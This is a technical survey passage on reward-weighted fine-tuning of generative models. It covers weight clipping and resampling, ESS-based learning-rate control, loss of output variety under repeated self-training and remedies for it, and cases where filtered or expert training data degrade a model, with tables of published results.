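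In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. With unweighted training, the network began to separate the two rare digits only at step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it had improved on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of the same process, weighted and unweighted training eventually reached the same solution.

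Generative models differ from classifiers when the data contain several answers to the same prompt. The model cannot give each answer a probability of one, so the weights still affect how it divides the probability among them. If every prompt has only one answer, a large model could memorise all the answers, good and bad. Park and colleagues note that always-positive weights may then, in theory, produce the same result as training on the data without weights. Filtering avoids this because it gives rejected examples a weight of zero.

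Fine-tuning normally ends too soon for the effect to disappear completely. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights its behaviour took over 100 epochs to settle.

### Clipping, normalising and resampling

The simplest remedy for uneven weights is to cap them. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) trained a clothes-folding robot using exponential weights based on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Larchenko limited the advantage to between −2 and 2 before taking the exponential, so no weight could be more than e⁴, or about 55, times another. This guarantees an effective sample size of at least 7% of the sample, whatever the rewards are. However, the weights no longer reflect differences in advantage beyond the limits, so an exceptional attempt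 may count no more than a good one.

Developers can stop easy prompts from dominating by dividing each weight by the total for its prompt, which is how *BRAT* (2026) writes the weights in reward-weighted regression. The baseline in advantage-weighted regression has a similar effect. Without either, when β = 1, an answer with a reward of 5 to an easy prompt has about 20 times the weight of an answer with a reward of 2 to a hard one. Dividing by the total gives every prompt the same influence, even one with only bad answers, but the weights within each prompt stay just as uneven.

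A third approach is to draw examples with probabilities proportional to their weights and give them equal weight in the loss. The expected gradient is the same as with reweighting, but training can be more stable. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) demonstrates this on a small problem with two groups of data. One group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so reweighting multiplies its loss by six. Near the best solution, at a learning rate of 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that each reweighted step increases the expected squared error by about 30%, while each resampled step reduces it by 45%. In the paper's simulation, the reweighted run drifted to a worse solution and the resampled run stayed near the best one.

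Larchenko used this approach for the folding robot, partly to save computation, since the training program rarely had to load and decode images with low weights. But the same network also learned to predict things like the chance of success, and uneven sampling would have biased those predictions, so Larchenko had to add correcting weights to their losses. The system won the simulation round of a competition with 62 teams, successfully folding 79.6% of garments, but Larchenko did not test how much the sampling method contributed. Resampling adds no new information, so if a few examples have most of the weight, the model will train on them repeatedly and may still memorise them.

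### Importance ratios and ESS-based step control

Reward weights are easy to confuse with importance ratios, which correct for stale data. An importance ratio is the probability of an output under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. It does not measure whether the output is good. Importance ratios start at 1 and become uneven as the current model moves away from the one that generated the data, and clipping them makes the correction less accurate. Reward weights are uneven by design because they define the training target, so clipping them changes that target. Some methods adjust for both kinds of unevenness. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), for example, describes normalising advantages within a prompt and clipping likelihood ratios as separate steps.

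ESS can measure how uneven either is. Huang and colleagues studied importance ratios in asynchronous training, where some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from slightly older versions. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with data up to ten updates old. The ESS collapsed first, then the model moved abruptly away from the version that had generated the data, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Capping the ratios at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried, but did not prevent it.

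Their solution shrinks the learning rate when the ESS falls, multiplying it by the square root of the current ESS divided by the ESS in on-policy training. If the ESS falls to a quarter of its on-policy value, the learning rate halves. They combined this with the existing cap and a reward baseline designed to minimise noise. The model solved 71.6% of held-out problems, compared with 40.2% for the base model and 72.0% for a model trained on fresh data. Training took 31% less GPU time than with fresh data. An efficient version of the baseline calculation increased the time per update by 19% and memory use by 14%.

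*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) penalises the variance of the ratios instead of clipping individual ones. It reports better results than hard clipping on a range of reasoning tests.

Lowering the learning rate might also help with uneven reward weights, although Huang and colleagues did not test this. Smaller steps would limit the damage from a batch with one or two dominant examples, but they would not make the batch more informative. On a fixed dataset, the same examples would dominate again in the next epoch.

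## Why does repeating the procedure make outputs alike?

Several small rounds of reward weighting avoid the very uneven weights of one large round. But if each round samples from the latest model, the effects multiply, and the outputs become more and more alike.

### The effect of N ideal rounds

Let p₀ be the base model's distribution. One ideal round produces a distribution proportional to w · p₀. The next round samples from that distribution and applies the weights again, which gives w² · p₀. After N rounds,

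q(y) = w(y)^N · p₀(y) / E[w^N],

where E is an average over the base model's samples.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of output equally often, with weights of 1.0 and 0.9. After N rounds, the ratio of the first kind to the second is (1/0.9)^N, which is about 2.9 after 10 rounds and 194 after 50. The second kind falls from 50% of outputs to 26% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. If the weights are also the rewards, the average reward rises from 0.95 to 0.974 and then to just under 1, a total gain of about 5%.

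With exponential weights, w^N equals exp(Nβr), so adding rounds has the same ideal effect as raising β. With binary weights and a fixed threshold, only the first ideal round changes anything, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any power. A filter that keeps the top tenth of samples in each round continues to narrow the outputs, because its threshold rises as the model improves.

The multiplication continues even if each round restarts from the base model's parameters, because the training samples still come from the latest model. Sampling from the base model in every round would stop it, but would also give up the extra reward.

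### What survives in the limit

Fan and colleagues prove the w^N formula for flow-matching models, assuming that the model fits its target perfectly in every round. They also prove that if all weights are positive and a single output has the highest reward, the distribution converges to a Dirac delta, which puts all the probability on that output, so the model generates the same image every time. In their experiments, they trained Stable Diffusion 3 on the prompt "a cat in the sky", using a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, as the reward. Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, it produced nearly identical images.

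*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* studies repeated training on outputs chosen by users, who pick one of K candidates with probability proportional to exp(r). As K grows, this approaches reward weighting with w = exp(r). When K is small, each round changes the model less, because no output can become more than K times as likely.

The paper proves that this process converges to the base model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a model that can fit any distribution, a reward with an upper limit, and a base model that sometimes produces outputs at that limit. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions, because weighting them equally doesn't change their ratios.

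Learned reward models rarely give two images exactly the same score, so the single-winner result is more relevant to them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, a correctness check gives every right answer a reward of 1. Models trained this way often lose some of the right answers they started with, although in theory they should keep them all. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers. As training made the model more accurate, its correct outputs concentrated on one of the six.

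### Why equally good outputs disappear

One reason is chance. Suppose a model gives two equally good kinds of answer equally often, and a developer draws ten samples. The split will be exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time. If it is six to four, a model that fits the samples perfectly will produce the two kinds 60% and 40% of the time, and the next ten samples will come from that distribution. Nothing pulls the proportions back to even, so they drift until one kind disappears. A kind that makes up 10% of outputs has a 35% chance of being absent from the next ten samples, and if it is absent, it has no weight in training, however high its reward.

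A short calculation gives the average speed of this loss. Let H be the chance that two random outputs are of different kinds. If a model copies the proportions in n samples exactly, two of its outputs trace back to the same sample with probability 1/n, in which case they match. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two outputs from the previous model. After t rounds, the expected value is therefore

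H_t = H_0 · (1 − 1/n)^t.

When the weights are uneven, the chance that two outputs trace back to the same sample is 1/ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size. ESS therefore replaces n, provided that the weights are unrelated to the kind of output. With an ESS of 50, H falls by 2% per round and by about half over 35 rounds. The loss depends on the number of samples for each prompt rather than the size of the whole dataset. If a prompt has four correct answers, H should fall by a quarter per round under this formula, though real networks share information across prompts and won't follow it exactly.

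Biologists call this process genetic drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested the analogy on networks trained repeatedly on their own outputs, without any reward. An image model trained on handwritten digits went from 30 kinds of output to one within 15 rounds. This was faster than predicted from chance alone, because the model also favoured its most common outputs. Networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than predicted, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data.

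In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), Li, Galhotra and Cardie found the same effect with rewards. They trained a toy model with 300 possible answers, including two equally likely kinds of correct answer, using a GRPO-style method with 8, 16 or 32 samples per step. The probabilities of the two kinds diverged, generally more with smaller samples.

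They then ran 900 trials with a KL penalty, and in two-thirds of these one kind was rarer from the start. In 92.4% of trials, a correct kind became so rare that the model would produce it less than once per step on average. Only 2.6% of those kinds recovered within the next 200 updates. GRPO uses signed weights, unlike reward-weighted likelihood, but both methods learn from small samples of the model's own output, so both can have this problem.

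Incomplete training can make outputs less varied even without unlucky sampling. In a toy experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO concentrated the model's outputs on whichever of three correct answers it was initially most likely to give. More common answers appear in more samples, so they receive larger updates.

The same calculation applies to the first gradient step of reward weighting. Suppose a model stores one adjustable score per answer and assigns probabilities of 60% and 10% to two correct answers. The first step raises the common answer's score six times as much as the rare one's. Training to a perfect fit would restore the six-to-one ratio, but stopping early and drawing new samples would increase the imbalance.

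### Mixing in reference data

Developers can slow or stop the narrowing by adding data from a fixed source, such as real images or the base model's own outputs, in every round. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives a formula for where the process settles when users choose from a very large number of candidates. The table applies this formula to the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, using reference data with equal amounts of each kind.

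| Reference data in each round | Better kind | Worse kind | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 70% | 30% | 0.970 |
| 50% | 53% | 47% | 0.953 |

Zhao and colleagues prove that the process converges with a finite number of candidates, K, if the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K. For four candidates, that is more than 75%. Whether the process also converges with a smaller share is an open question.

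*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When the reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised, the class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

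Reference data also protects against chance losses, though for this the number of examples matters more than their share. Gilestro calculates that, without rewards, one real example per round preserves about two-thirds of the original variety, measured by H, and ten preserve 95%. In his calculation, these figures hold however many generated examples are added. In the experiment with handwritten digits, about 10% real data kept all 30 kinds of output. Rare kinds need much more real data, because an item that makes up one in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000.

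*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows that a model can still converge to the reference distribution even if the share of reference data shrinks towards zero, as long as the total correction keeps growing and the sampling noise becomes negligible by comparison. This result also does not cover rewards.

A more targeted approach is to replay stored examples. Li and colleagues save varied correct answers from the base model, and train on an answer only when the model has become less likely to produce it than at the start. On six mathematics benchmarks, their 0.5-billion-parameter model had an average pass@8 of 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 44.2% for the base model. The method in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* stores one verified example of each kind of solution and replays them all equally, which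 increased accuracy and variety in all five task areas tested.

### Penalising drift from the base model

Fan and colleagues instead add a penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Computing this distance during training is impractical, so they prove an upper bound that depends on the squared difference between two flow models' velocities. Their loss for each image is

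w · (error in the predicted velocity)² + α · (difference from the base model's velocity)²,

where a larger α keeps the model closer to its base. They call the method ORW-CFM-W2. The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 3, averaged over 64 images, for this method and two others. RAFT is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and ReFT is another method that trains on samples selected or weighted by reward. Variety is the average distance between images in CLIP's internal representation.

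| Method | CLIP score | Variety | CLIP score with penalty | Variety with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.69 | 4.78 | – | – |
| Fan and colleagues' method | 33.63 | 3.47 | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 | 32.03 | 3.63 |

Every method scored higher than the base model on the trained reward but lower on variety. RAFT without a penalty made the worst trade, losing more than half the variety for a 2% higher score. Surprisingly, the penalty increased the reward as well as the variety, possibly because the unpenalised models settled on a few decent images before finding better ones. But when the researchers trained a smaller model to produce images that compress well, a stronger penalty lowered the final reward.

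KL penalties work on the same principle when they penalise distance from the original base model, which gives training a fixed target. Penalising distance only from the previous round's model does not provide one, because exponential reward weighting already has that penalty built in, and its effects still multiply from round to round.

Even a penalty tied to the base model can be too weak. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that developers usually estimate the KL penalty from the current model's own samples. Once the model stops producing a certain kind of image, its samples contain no evidence of the loss, and the pressure to restore that kind of image weakens. They tested GRPO with and without a KL penalty, along with their own method, DRIFT. DRIFT leaves out images with outlying rewards, adds noise to the prompts during training, and gives a bonus to images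 that differ from others in the same group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward.

| Model | Reward | DreamSim variety | CLIP variety | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.265 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.111 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.110 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.143 | 44.9 |

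The last three columns measure variety. The KL penalty recovered only a little of the variety that GRPO had lost, and none of it by the CLIP measure. DRIFT did better, but its largest gain was on DreamSim, which it had used during training. On the other two measures, its images were only a little over half as varied as the base model's. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the KL penalty slightly increased variety without reducing the reward. These results are for GRPO, so they show that collapse also happens outside reward-weighted likelihood, but they don't measure how severe it would be with reward-weighted likelihood.

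### When people disagree about what is best

Whether disagreement among users preserves variety depends on how their choices combine. In the model studied by Zhao and colleagues, random differences in taste affect each candidate independently and average out to a single score per output. Without reference data, only the outputs with the highest average score remain.

When the procedure is repeated, a tiny change in the reward can reverse the order of two outputs with almost the same score and move all the probability from one to the other. Enough reference data prevents such jumps. For example, with two candidates and 75% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most 2.5 percentage points.

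In Wei and Zhang's model of two user groups with consistent preferences, both groups' favourite outputs can survive repeated training if users choose from many candidates. Suppose 70% of users give output X three times the weight of Y, while 30% do the reverse. Repeated training then settles at 90% X and 10% Y. As Y becomes rare, the minority's choices concentrate on the few remaining examples, which stops the decline. But Y disappears if the minority is 25% of users or less.

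Some curators may also be hostile. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang assumed that users liked aeroplanes most and trucks least, then reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When they chose the reversals to do the most damage, the model ended up producing mostly the least popular classes, and its average true reward fell over successive rounds. Random reversals did less harm, and the model still produced a reasonable share of users' favourite classes. Adding real images brought the class proportions closer to those in the original dataset, but not to what users wanted.

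### Intended concentration and damage

Concentration is sometimes the right outcome. If one motor command is best for a robot arm, a model that always produces it has learned the task. But an image generator that shows users four candidates needs variety, and a reward that scores each image separately gives the model no incentive to produce it.

Under the tilted distribution, the probability ratio between two outputs with equal rewards should stay the same as in the base model, so any change in it comes from the training process and not from the reward. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) applies a similar idea to correct answers. It measures the effective number of distinct solutions as exp(H), where H here is the entropy of solution types among valid correct answers. Two equally common types count as 2, while a 194-to-1 split counts as 1.03. Moving probability from wrong answers to right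 ones doesn't reduce this number, and neither does wording the same solution more uniformly.

When rewards differ, the difference may not justify losing the lower-scoring outputs. A gap between 1.0 and 0.9 may reflect a real preference, or it may be within the reward model's error, in which case 50 rounds would almost eliminate a kind of output for no real benefit. Training can also continue after it has stopped being useful. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that once a model can effectively solve a problem, further updates mainly concentrate probability on the answers it already favours. This would help explain why pass@k at large k sometimes falls.

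## When do the training examples themselves pull the model down?

Outside data can slow the loss of variety, but it can also make a model worse. One reason is that reward weighting guides the model towards something better than the distribution the examples came from, but that distribution may be weaker than the base model.

### When the best examples are still not good enough

Suppose the rewards of a source's outputs follow a normal distribution. Keeping the better of two random outputs raises the average reward by 0.56 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth raises it by 1.75. If the source's average reward is two standard deviations below the base model's, a model that imitates the top tenth perfectly still ends up worse than the base model. Exponential weights with βσ = 2 could close the gap, but only by putting most of the weight on a small fraction of the examples.

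Something similar seems to happen with Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which people chose between two generated images for the same prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newer and stronger SDXL, and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training only on the chosen images amounts to using binary weights. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SUDO* on two base models, using 500 prompts. ImageReward, like PickScore, is a model of human preferences.

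| Base model | PickScore before | PickScore after | ImageReward before | ImageReward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.57 | 21.10 | −14.8 | 45.0 |
| SDXL | 22.10 | 21.48 | 50.6 | 30.9 |

The older model improved, but the stronger one, SDXL, got worse. Wallace and colleagues reported the same pattern in their 2023 paper on Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for image models. PickScore was trained on an earlier version of Pick-a-Pic, so SDXL's drop in PickScore is close to a drop in the trained reward. Nine of SDXL's ten average scores on two other sets of prompts also fell.

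Peng and colleagues suggest that the training images were much better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces but not clearly better than SDXL's. The scores fit this explanation, since the PickScore gap between the two models shrank from 1.53 to 0.38, as one would expect if both were learning to imitate the same images. However, they trained SDXL with batches of 96 instead of 2,048, so the data may not be the only cause. *ToPO* (2026) also found a lower PickScore for SDXL after training on chosen images (21.48, compared with 21.87), but it evaluated released models, so this may be the same training run. People's choices still contained useful information, since a DPO-style objective, which also uses the rejected images, improved SDXL's PickScore on the same dataset.

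Language models can lose more performance. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a project that creates training data for software agents, fine-tuned the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on three existing datasets. The base model averaged 0.441 on six benchmarks. The average fell to 0.373 after training on 66,000 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 0.281 after training on about 60,000 examples from another collection. A third dataset, with 260 examples, left it almost unchanged at 0.436. These results don't show whether the examples were worse than GLM-4.6's own work or just different from it.

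### Why correct text can also do harm

Even correct text can cause problems if the base model would have written it differently. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training text has probability p, the likelihood loss pushes its score up with strength 1 − p, so the push is 99 times stronger for a token with a probability of 1% (0.99) than for one with a probability of 99% (0.01). When an expert's style is unfamiliar to the model, much of the training may go into changing the model's style, which could disrupt other abilities.

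The 1/p(y) weight mentioned earlier comes from a short derivation in *On the Generalization of SFT*. For a prompt with one reference answer y*, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is −∇log p(y*). This equals a sum over all possible answers in which only y* counts:

Σ 1[y = y*] · (−∇log p(y)),

where 1[y = y*] is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for every other answer. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y) turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

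E[ (1[y = y*] / p(y)) · (−∇log p(y)) ].

Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to a policy gradient that gives a reward of 1 for an exact match, multiplied by 1/p(y). If the model would write the reference answer once in 1,000 attempts, a match has a weight of 1,000. This factor is less extreme than it looks because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't sample answers from the model, the rarity of a match cancels its large weight on average, and the push on a token's score never exceeds 1.

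DFT, which this paper introduced, multiplies the push by p, making it p(1 − p). This is largest for a token with a probability of 50% and only about 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%. The effect is the same as maximising the token's probability instead of its logarithm. The paper suggests that DFT may work because text a model finds hard to predict is more likely to be noise.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions to math problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised every model's average score over five tests but lowered some individual scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 15.9% to 12.6% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 27.1% with DFT. The seven-billion-parameter version's score on AIME 2024 fell from 6.7% to 2.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, a loss of just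 over one problem per attempt.

Selecting examples by reward did not always prevent such losses. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the highest-scoring response to each of 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 62.2% to 54.9%, although its average across eight programming languages barely changed. The UltraFeedback scores measured the general quality of responses, so the model got worse at something other than what the reward measured.

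Training on another model's text can also improve a model. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 45,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, after removing solutions that failed an automatic check. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data raised the average score from 15.9% to 29.2%, and no score fell below the base model's. This run used three passes over the data instead of one, so better solutions may not explain the whole difference. Training on the model's own correct answers (see the next section) raised all five scores.

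### When the correction becomes unstable

DFT can cause its own kind of degradation. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* analyses it as a form of reward-weighted regression, using the earlier lower bound on the average reward. DFT's weights make this bound tighter than ordinary fine-tuning does whenever the model gives the examples different probabilities. But the weights change with the model, which can create the feedback loop described earlier.

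Suppose a model gives two example answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Weighting them by these probabilities produces an effective sample size of 1.8. If training raises the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged, the effective sample size falls to 1.3. The model then learns mostly from the first answer, which raises its probability further. According to the analysis, this feedback makes training unstable and moves the model away from the base model.

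The paper proposes a method called ASFT, which adds a KL penalty to DFT:

DFT loss + λ · KL(base model ‖ current model).

This version of the KL divergence averages over the base model's token probabilities, so the penalty becomes large if the current model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the base model. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of medical questions after training LLaMA-2-7B on different amounts of medical data. The base model scored 31.4%.

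| Method | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.3% | 31.9% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 33.1% | 38.1% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

DFT made the model worse than the base model only with the smallest dataset. The base model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little accuracy to lose. The KL penalty alone kept the model close to its original accuracy, so ASFT's gain seems to come from combining the penalty with DFT's weights.

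DFT did not show this problem in mathematics. With 10,000 examples, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 12.6% to 27.8%, just below ASFT's 28.8%. Results may differ between subjects because facts a model doesn't know appear as unlikely tokens, to which DFT gives little weight. *On the Generalization of SFT* acknowledges that ordinary fine-tuning may remain the most efficient way to teach facts.

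*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using ASFT at a much larger scale, to fine-tune a 744-billion-parameter model, and credits the combination of token weights and KL penalty with preventing damage to the model.

### Rewriting the examples to suit the model

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can change the data. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, rewrite expert solutions so that they resemble what the base model would write. Their target is the base model's own distribution restricted to acceptable answers:

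q(y) = p(y) / P(acceptable) if y is acceptable, and 0 otherwise.

For a mathematics problem, an acceptable answer uses information from the expert's solution and reaches the correct result. The base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being acceptable has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all distributions that produce only acceptable answers. It is the tilted distribution for binary weights, so rejection sampling would produce it, but this is impractical when a problem is so hard that the model almost never succeeds.

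The researchers' method, projection sampling, starts from the expert's solution and works as follows:

1. Cut the current version of the solution at a random point.
2. Show the base model the expert's solution and the part before the cut, and ask it to continue in its own words.
3. Accept or reject the new version at random, favouring text that the base model would be likely to write without seeing the expert's solution. The acceptance rule also corrects for how easily the prompt produces each version.
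4. Repeat, gradually extending the process to the whole solution.

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions with ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten ones. In the table, "other abilities" is the average score on tests of skills outside the training subject.

| Training subject | Measure | Base model | Expert solutions | Rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New problems | 31.5% | 24.3% | 49.5% |
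| Mathematics | Other abilities | 42.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Chemistry | New problems | 34.3% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| Chemistry | Other abilities | 59.7% | 52.0% | 58.6% |
| Medicine | New problems | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Medicine | Other abilities | 59.7% | 35.3% | 51.6% |

Imitating expert solutions in mathematics made the model worse at mathematics, while training on rewritten solutions to the same problems raised its score above the 45.7% achieved by GRPO. In chemistry and medicine, the model learned the new subject from expert solutions but got worse at other skills. For example, training on expert medical solutions lowered its accuracy on school arithmetic from 91.8% to 36.4%, while training on rewritten ones lowered it to 83.3%.

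Rewriting did not protect every skill. After medical training, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 52.3% with the rewritten solutions and 61.4% with the originals, compared with 68.7% for the base model. Repeated revision seems to matter. In chemistry, asking the base model to rewrite each solution only once led to a score of 61.3%, no better than using the original. The rewritten text also has to suit the model being trained. When Karan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on solutions rewritten for a different model, Olmo, it did much worse than with any other method. The computation needed for rewriting rises with the square of a solution's length, but rewriting is done only once, before training.

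### Examples that pass by luck

A filter can also let bad examples through. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), using four million Reddit comments. An automatic toxicity filter gave each comment a reward of 0 if harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. The researchers fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on either all the comments or only those with a reward of 0. They then replaced every −5 at random with 0 or −10, which left the average reward about the same but let half of the moderately toxic comments pass the filter.

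| Method | Original rewards | Randomised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all comments | −3.51 | −3.48 |
| Training on comments with reward 0 | −0.74 | −1.61 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Luck made filtering less effective, but it still worked better than training on all the comments. ILQL, the researchers' own method, did best. It learns to predict the expected reward of each possible next token and uses those predictions to adjust a model's choices as it writes. Because it also learns from the low-reward comments, it can predict a low reward for a risky type of comment even if some examples received a 0. These results compare the training methods with each other, so they don't show that any of them made GPT-2 worse than it was before fine-tuning.

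Mathematics has a similar problem when the reward depends only on the final answer. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. A filter that checks only the result would accept the first solution, and training on it would teach the model to repeat the mistake.

Drawing more samples per problem makes faulty solutions that happen to reach the right answer more common in the training data. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept up to four different ones with correct answers. A faulty method that reaches the right answer 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. If the model cannot solve a problem properly, every solution kept for it may be faulty, and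 each counts as much in training as a sound solution to an easier problem.

Setlur and colleagues found that solutions with incorrect or irrelevant steps often led the model to learn false patterns. As they added more correct-looking solutions to a fixed set of problems, performance could level off or fall below what the model had achieved with less data, though not necessarily below the base model. With a moderate number of solutions, the method worked well, and the model's own correct solutions were about as useful as twice as much data from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Setlur and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on wrong answers, using a DPO-style objective that targets the step where a solution goes wrong.

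### When filtering prevents the harm

Imperfect filters can still be much better than none. In a separate experiment, *daVinci-Agency* had GLM-4.6 work through chains of related changes to real software projects. GLM-4.6 also judged each result against the human programmers' code, scoring it from 0 to 1. The model could revise its work up to three times in response to feedback, and the filter discarded any run that still scored below 0.8. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own runs with and without this filter, listing 1,181 task descriptions for each version.

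| Test | Base model | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Tool use (Toolathlon) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| Data-science code (DS-1000) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| Scientific code (SciCode) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Without the filter, training made the model much worse than its base on software repairs and halved its average score. Filtering prevented most of this harm but did not improve the model broadly. The filtered model scored lower than the base model on two of the five tests, and its average was higher only because of its gain on scientific code. Across the other four tests, the average fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.485.

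The paper attributes the collapse to noise in the unfiltered runs, but noise does not fully explain it. In theory, a model trained on a large, unselected sample of its own outputs should stay the same, because it already produces good and bad outputs in those proportions. Perhaps the training tasks were harder than many of the test tasks, so the model learned habits from its failures and carried them over to problems it could previously solve. The training and test programs also gave the model different tools and instructions, which may have made the runs less representative of its normal behaviour.

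## What happens to language models trained only on their own correct answers?

A language model trained only on its own correct answers usually becomes more likely to answer correctly in a single attempt. However, when given many attempts, it is often less likely than the base model to find at least one correct answer, and some models become less accurate even in a single attempt. Poor or unfamiliar examples are unlikely to be the main cause of these declines, because the model wrote the examples itself and an automatic check confirmed their final answers.

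### Separating correct answers from wrong ones

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separately tested what models learn from their own correct and wrong answers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, the training loss is the sum of two parts. One part raises the probability of correct answers, and the other lowers the probability of wrong ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each part and compared the two copies with models trained using GRPO and PPO, which use both parts.

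The model trained on 7,500 problems from MATH. In each round, it answered 1,024 problems eight times each, and the researchers removed either the wrong or the correct answers before updating it. Correct-only training is therefore a form of filtered behaviour cloning with fresh samples in every round. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, from 256 answers per test problem. AMC23, like AIME, is a set of competition problems.

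| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

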